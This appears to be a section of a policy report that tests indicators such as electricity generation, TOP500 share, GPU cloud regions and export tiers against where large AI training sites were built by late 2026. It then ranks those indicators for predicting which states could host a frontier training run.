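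The estimated time before a state outside an agreement on frontier AI could host a training run is also the warning time for the agreement's members. They can lengthen it by restricting chip sales if chips are the slowest input to obtain. If a building or grid connection would take longer, tighter chip controls will delay the run only if they make chips the slowest input.

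## Testing the indicators against where large AI sites were built

By late 2026, enough large AI sites were running to check older indicators against them. The test below compares indicator values from 2023 to early 2025 with where those sites were built. Twelve countries are too few for serious statistics, but the test can show when an indicator points to the wrong places.

### The twelve countries

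A country counts as a host here if it had a site with at least 32,000 H100-equivalents in operation by the end of November 2026, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold uses computing power rather than megawatts because sites differ in how much computing they get from each megawatt. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China has 169 MW of IT power, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data. It probably runs on about 213,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. These equal about 31,900 H100s, so the site just misses the threshold. At the efficiency of the Abilene site in Texas, the same power would support about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

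The indicators in the table are:

- **GPU regions:** cloud regions with GPUs in the October 2023 census, for six of the countries.
- **TOP500:** the country's share of the systems on the November 2023 supercomputer list.
- **Electricity:** total generation in 2023, rounded.
- **AI index:** the rank in the 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which stands in for a readiness rank.
- **Tier:** the country's group in the January 2025 diffusion rule.

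| Country | GPU regions | TOP500 | Electricity (TWh) | AI index | Tier | Largest confirmed operating site (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 32% | 4,300 | 1 | 1 | 1,475,000 |
| Malaysia | 1 | Under 2% | 190 | Below 10 | 2 | 584,000 |
| United Kingdom | – | 3% | 290 | 3 | 1 | 124,000 |
| China | 27 | 21% | 9,500 | 2 | 3 | 81,000 |
| Norway | – | Under 2% | 150 | Below 10 | 1 | 51,000 |
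| United Arab Emirates | 0 | Under 2% | 160 | 5 | 2 | None confirmed |
| Saudi Arabia | – | Under 2% | 420 | Below 10 | 2 | None confirmed |
| India | – | Under 2% | 2,000 | 4 | 2 | None confirmed |
| France | – | 5% | 520 | 6 | 1 | None confirmed |
| Germany | – | 7% | 510 | 8 | 1 | None confirmed |
| Japan | 4 | 6% | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | None confirmed |
| South Korea | 4 | 2% | 600 | 7 | 1 | None confirmed |

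"None confirmed" means that this table's sources do not document a large enough site in operation in the country, though one may exist.

The Malaysian figure is newer than the 280,000 recorded in January. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) counts four more buildings at the site from October, assuming they were finished and at full capacity six months after a satellite image taken in spring. If that assumption is right, Malaysia can already host a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, for which the January total was too small.

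### How often each indicator was right

Five of the twelve countries are confirmed hosts. Suppose an analyst in early 2025 had named the five highest-ranked countries on each indicator as the future hosts:

| Indicator | Five countries named | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI index | United States, China, United Kingdom, India, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Electricity | China, United States, India, Japan, South Korea | 2 |
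| TOP500 | United States, China, Germany, Japan, France | 2 |

Picking five of the twelve countries at random would give 2.1 correct answers on average, and at least three correct answers 31% of the time. Electricity and the TOP500 therefore did no better than chance, and the index's lead is small enough to be luck. All three sets of picks included the United States and China, which are easy to identify without an indicator. Among the other ten countries, the index correctly identified one host, while electricity and the TOP500 identified none.

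The tiers did no better at separating hosts from non-hosts. Three of the seven Tier 1 countries in the table are hosts (43%), as are two of the five countries outside Tier 1 (40%). The census has six counts, too few to score in the same way, but Japan and South Korea each had four times as many GPU regions as Malaysia.

One or two more sites could change these scores. If India and Japan each turned out to have a large enough site, the number of hosts among the countries selected by electricity would rise from two to four. If Stargate UAE opens in December as expected, four of the five countries selected by the AI index will be hosts.

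### High scores without a confirmed large site

Slow grid connections were probably the deciding factor in South Korea, Japan and Germany. All three were in Tier 1, so chip supply was not the obstacle, and they have large economies and plenty of engineers. But Germany and parts of Japan have some of the longest waits for a connection, and South Korea is years late with a major power line. A developer who applied in one of these places in 2023 might still be waiting. Confidence in this explanation is moderate because some companies may have stayed away for commercial reasons.

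India generates more electricity than any country in the table except China and the United States. The deciding factor there was probably the time needed to deliver power and finish buildings, as at Colt's slow project in Mumbai. Confidence is low because the evidence comes from very few projects.

France is harder to explain. It had surplus electricity, sites promised quick grid connections and a place in Tier 1, so neither power nor chips easily explains why it had no confirmed site. It most likely lacked an early commitment from a customer with enough money. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at 5%, against about 25% of the world's GDP, so the continent's wealth evidently did not attract much computing. It also notes that large data centres take several years to build, so the results of French decisions in 2025 would appear only after the date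 of this test.

China is a host, but the indicators ranked it too high. It led the table on electricity and GPU regions, yet its largest confirmed site has about a seventh of the computing power of Malaysia's. Chips were the deciding input (high confidence). Zhangbei and Horinger have ample power but less efficient accelerators than American sites. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so these exports would add three million H100-equivalents to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China has. American export licensing could therefore change China's result faster than any investment in its grid.

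### Low scores with a large site

The older indicators failed most clearly for Malaysia. Its one GPU region offered only V100s, and its electricity generation was about 2% of China's. Foreign companies' money and demand decided the outcome, together with land and power that they could get quickly. Nusajaya is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Singapore had paused approvals for new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports $51.4 billion of digital investment in Malaysia in 2023 and 2024, most of it in Johor, and describes the land connection to Singapore as a major advantage.

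Fortune (2025) notes that Malaysian data centres can compete with facilities worldwide for AI training because it can be done far from users. A country's own demand for AI is therefore a weak guide to whether it will host training.

Indonesia, which is not in the table, had a similar success on Batam, an island close to Singapore, where Globaia lists an Oracle site with about 84,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who assessed each country separately would have missed both sites, which were built partly because a neighbour was short of room.

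Norway's site is smaller, and an American company, CoreWeave, runs it in a data centre that the local developer Bulk Infrastructure was already building in January 2024. The deciding input was power at a site that was nearly ready. Norway generates much less electricity than Germany or Japan, but that was irrelevant at this scale because running the site's 42 MW of computing equipment all year would use only about 0.2% of national generation.

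The British result depended on one company, Google, whose data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, has an estimated 133,000 of its own TPUs. The site opened in September 2025, about 20 months after work on the land began, despite Britain's long queue for grid connections. Google had presumably arranged its power before construction. The AI index gave the right result for the United Kingdom, but the country's score was based partly on British research and government policy, which do not explain why the site exists.

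The Emirates had no GPU regions in 2023 but came fifth in the AI index, so the two indicators gave different results. It is not yet clear which was more accurate, because the first phase of Stargate UAE was not due to open until December, and Epoch AI notes a delay of more than a year at a similar data centre in Ajman. The deciding factor was American permission to import chips. Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, the month after President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Meanwhile, Core42, a subsidiary of G42, was running about 72,000 H100-equivalents in New York State. The Emirates had therefore already passed the threshold by ownership, though not within their own territory.

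Saudi Arabia also had to wait for chip approvals. They came in November 2025, the same month Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre there with Humain, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Even with an immediate start, such a site would probably not have opened before 2027.

### From cleared land to working chips

The sites outside the United States took similar amounts of time to open once construction began. The dates come from Globaia and Epoch AI's pages for Nusajaya and Stargate UAE.

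| Site | Work begins | First AI capacity | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | June 2023 | December 2024 | 19 |
| Horinger, China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |
| Waltham Cross, United Kingdom | January 2024 | September 2025 | 20 |
| CoreWeave's site, Norway | By January 2024 | July 2025 | 18 |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | December 2026 (expected) | 18 |

The times are similar across countries, even though a German-style connection queue and Emirati central planning should produce very different schedules. This is probably because most national differences arise earlier, when developers look for land, power and permits. Projects that cannot get these do not appear on the list. Some dates are also inferred. Epoch AI assumed, for instance, that Horinger's first building needed three months of fitting-out.

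The table suggests that chips already running or construction under way at a site are a better indicator than any of the five tested. By early 2025, every confirmed host had one or the other at a site that later passed the threshold. The Emirates did not, and they still had no confirmed host site by late November 2026. Anyone who knew the sites' locations could have seen this in satellite images.

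That record looks better than it should, however, because the list starts from sites that Epoch AI expected to be finished. It largely omits projects that developers abandoned after clearing the land, so the comparison can't show how often construction starts but is never finished. Known delays in New Jersey and New Mexico suggest that visible construction is strong evidence but not a guarantee.

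### Planned sites

Counting plans as capacity would have changed the result for several countries.

| Country | Planned capacity | State of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,263 MW at one Microsoft site in Wisconsin in 2028 | Partly built |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,000 MW at Stargate UAE by January 2028 | First 200 MW due in December 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 500 MW for xAI and Humain | Announced in November 2025 |
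| China | 351 MW at Horinger in early 2028 | 170 MW operating |
| Malaysia | 8,542 MW across Johor | Many projects at different stages |
| United Kingdom | 1,400 MW nationwide by 2030 | Disclosed by developers |

The Johor total comes from TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026), which warns buyers not to confuse announced capacity with what they can use. Nusajaya's 473 MW is less than 6% of that total, and shortages of grid capacity and water may prevent some of the rest from being built. The British total comes from Xie and colleagues, whose inventory ranks the United Kingdom third in the world in 2030 because of a 28-fold expansion since 2024.

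Plans may still correctly indicate which country leads. The five sites with the largest planned capacity on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States, and Epoch AI already covers 15 sites in Texas alone.

### Limits of the test

Choosing the countries in 2026 affects the result. Norway and Malaysia are interesting partly because they have large sites, so a selection made in 2023 might have left them out and included Italy or Singapore instead. Adding dozens of countries with low scores and no sites would make every indicator look more accurate, since each would correctly predict that no sites were built there.

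The data on where large AI sites were built are uncertain too. Epoch AI's list misses perhaps half of the world's AI computing. It leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, so it may miss older campuses in Japan and South Korea. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites on the September list were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. A secret government site would not appear on the list. The entries also change. Horinger was listed at 117,000 H100-equivalents in the September data and 81,000 in Epoch AI's November revision.

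Using data from a different date could change the results. In Globaia's copy of the data, total capacity at the listed sites grows about sixfold between January 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, Carnegie counted Australia among the US allies without a major site, but by August a site in Melbourne had probably opened with about 46,000 H100-equivalents. The United Arab Emirates could become a host within weeks.

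A deeper problem is that American export policy affected where large AI sites were built, which is what the indicators are supposed to predict. If China had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips, it might have used its huge electricity supply to run some of the world's largest AI sites, and electricity would look like a good indicator. The tiers are hard to test because the United States never enforced the caps on chip exports to Tier 2 countries. Malaysia's growth therefore does not show that a Tier 2 country could have built Nusajaya under those caps.

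Finally, the test measures where companies chose to build. Germany's lack of a confirmed site is evidence that investors found better places, but not that the German government could not find 45 MW for a project it considered vital. The same is probably true of most other countries with no confirmed site. The test does not measure whether their governments would try to find the power.

### Capability and conduct in the nuclear case

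Research on nuclear weapons offers a longer record of comparing what states can do with what they go on to do. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, scored states on seven resources for making a bomb, including uranium deposits, nuclear engineers and electricity production. Both technological capability and security threats helped to explain which states started weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost Nuclear*, found that around 30 countries had built plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, while only ten countries are known to have built weapons, so capability alone identifies far too many states. Germany and Japan have had the technical means for decades without building a bomb, while Pakistan and North Korea built one from much weaker industrial bases. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found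 that many variables from earlier studies did little to improve predictions about cases not used to fit the statistical models. Similarly, a hosting score can help to identify states able to carry out a prohibited training run, but it is weak evidence that any of them intends to.

### Ranking the indicators in normal trade

This ranking of indicators is for predicting which countries will host large sites over the next two years, assuming chips and foreign companies can still cross borders. It is based on the test and the evidence for each indicator. Each confidence level applies to the indicator's place in the ranking.

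| Rank | Indicator | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing power at the largest operating site | High | A working site rarely disappears within two years |
| 2 | Large sites under construction | Moderate | Construction preceded every confirmed host, but abandoned projects are missing |
| 3 | Current export status | Moderate | It explains China's weak chips and the late Emirati start |
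| 4 | Time to power | Moderate | It fits Germany, Japan and South Korea but not Waltham Cross |
| 5 | Composite AI index | Low | It named three hosts out of five, which could be luck |
| 6 | Cloud regions with GPUs | Low | They pointed to the two giants but away from Malaysia |
| 7 | Total electricity generation | Moderate | It did no better than chance |
| 8 | Diffusion-rule tier | Moderate | Hosts were about as common outside Tier 1 as inside it |
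| 9 | TOP500 share | Moderate | It did no better than chance and measures the wrong kind of computing |

A few more cases could easily change the order of the last five indicators. The gap between them and the top four is more reliable, because the top four describe specific sites or the conditions for building one, while most of the last five describe a whole country.

The test did not score talent or announced investment. Both probably belong in the lower half of the ranking (moderate confidence). Malaysia is the main counterexample to using talent as an indicator, and announcements such as Musk's Saudi plan can precede working chips by years. Signed contracts for a site with power would rank much higher than an announced sum.

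### Ranking the indicators after a supply cut-off

No country in the table has lost both chip imports and foreign operators, so the order below cannot be tested against an actual outcome. It is based on what a training run needs and on China's experience under export controls, which is only a partial case.

| Rank | Indicator | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerators that domestic companies own and operate at one site | High | The state can use them at once |
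| 2 | Domestic production of accelerators | High | It is the only lasting source of replacements |
| 3 | Engineers who have run a large cluster | Moderate | The state has to handle failures without foreign help |
| 4 | Computing power at the largest site, whoever owns it | Moderate | The state could seize the chips but might not keep them running |
| 5 | Electricity that the government can redirect | Low | It matters more if the state relies on inefficient chips |
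| 6 | Time to power for a new site | Moderate | A connection is of little use without chips to install |
| 7 | Cloud regions, TOP500 share, AI indices and old tiers | Moderate | None shows who controls a large cluster |

American export status matters before the cut-off, because it affects how many chips a state can collect, but not afterwards, when the cut-off has already determined it. Total electricity generation is still too broad to be useful, but a government's power to redirect electricity from other users becomes relevant when the government no longer has to attract investors.

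Domestic production ranks second even though China's output is small by American standards. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Such low output is a serious handicap in competing with the leading companies, but a much smaller obstacle to a single run that needs 32,000 H100-equivalents. Apart from China and the United States, no country in the table has a comparable domestic source of accelerators.

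The two rankings order the confirmed hosts very differently. Malaysia has the largest site outside the United States in the table, but Epoch AI does not know who owns its chips. Google owns the British site and the design of the chips inside it, and CoreWeave owns the chips in Norway. At Horinger, a Chinese company owns the site and makes the accelerators. China's largest confirmed site is smaller than Malaysia's or Britain's, but it is the most likely to keep working if American companies and suppliers leave.
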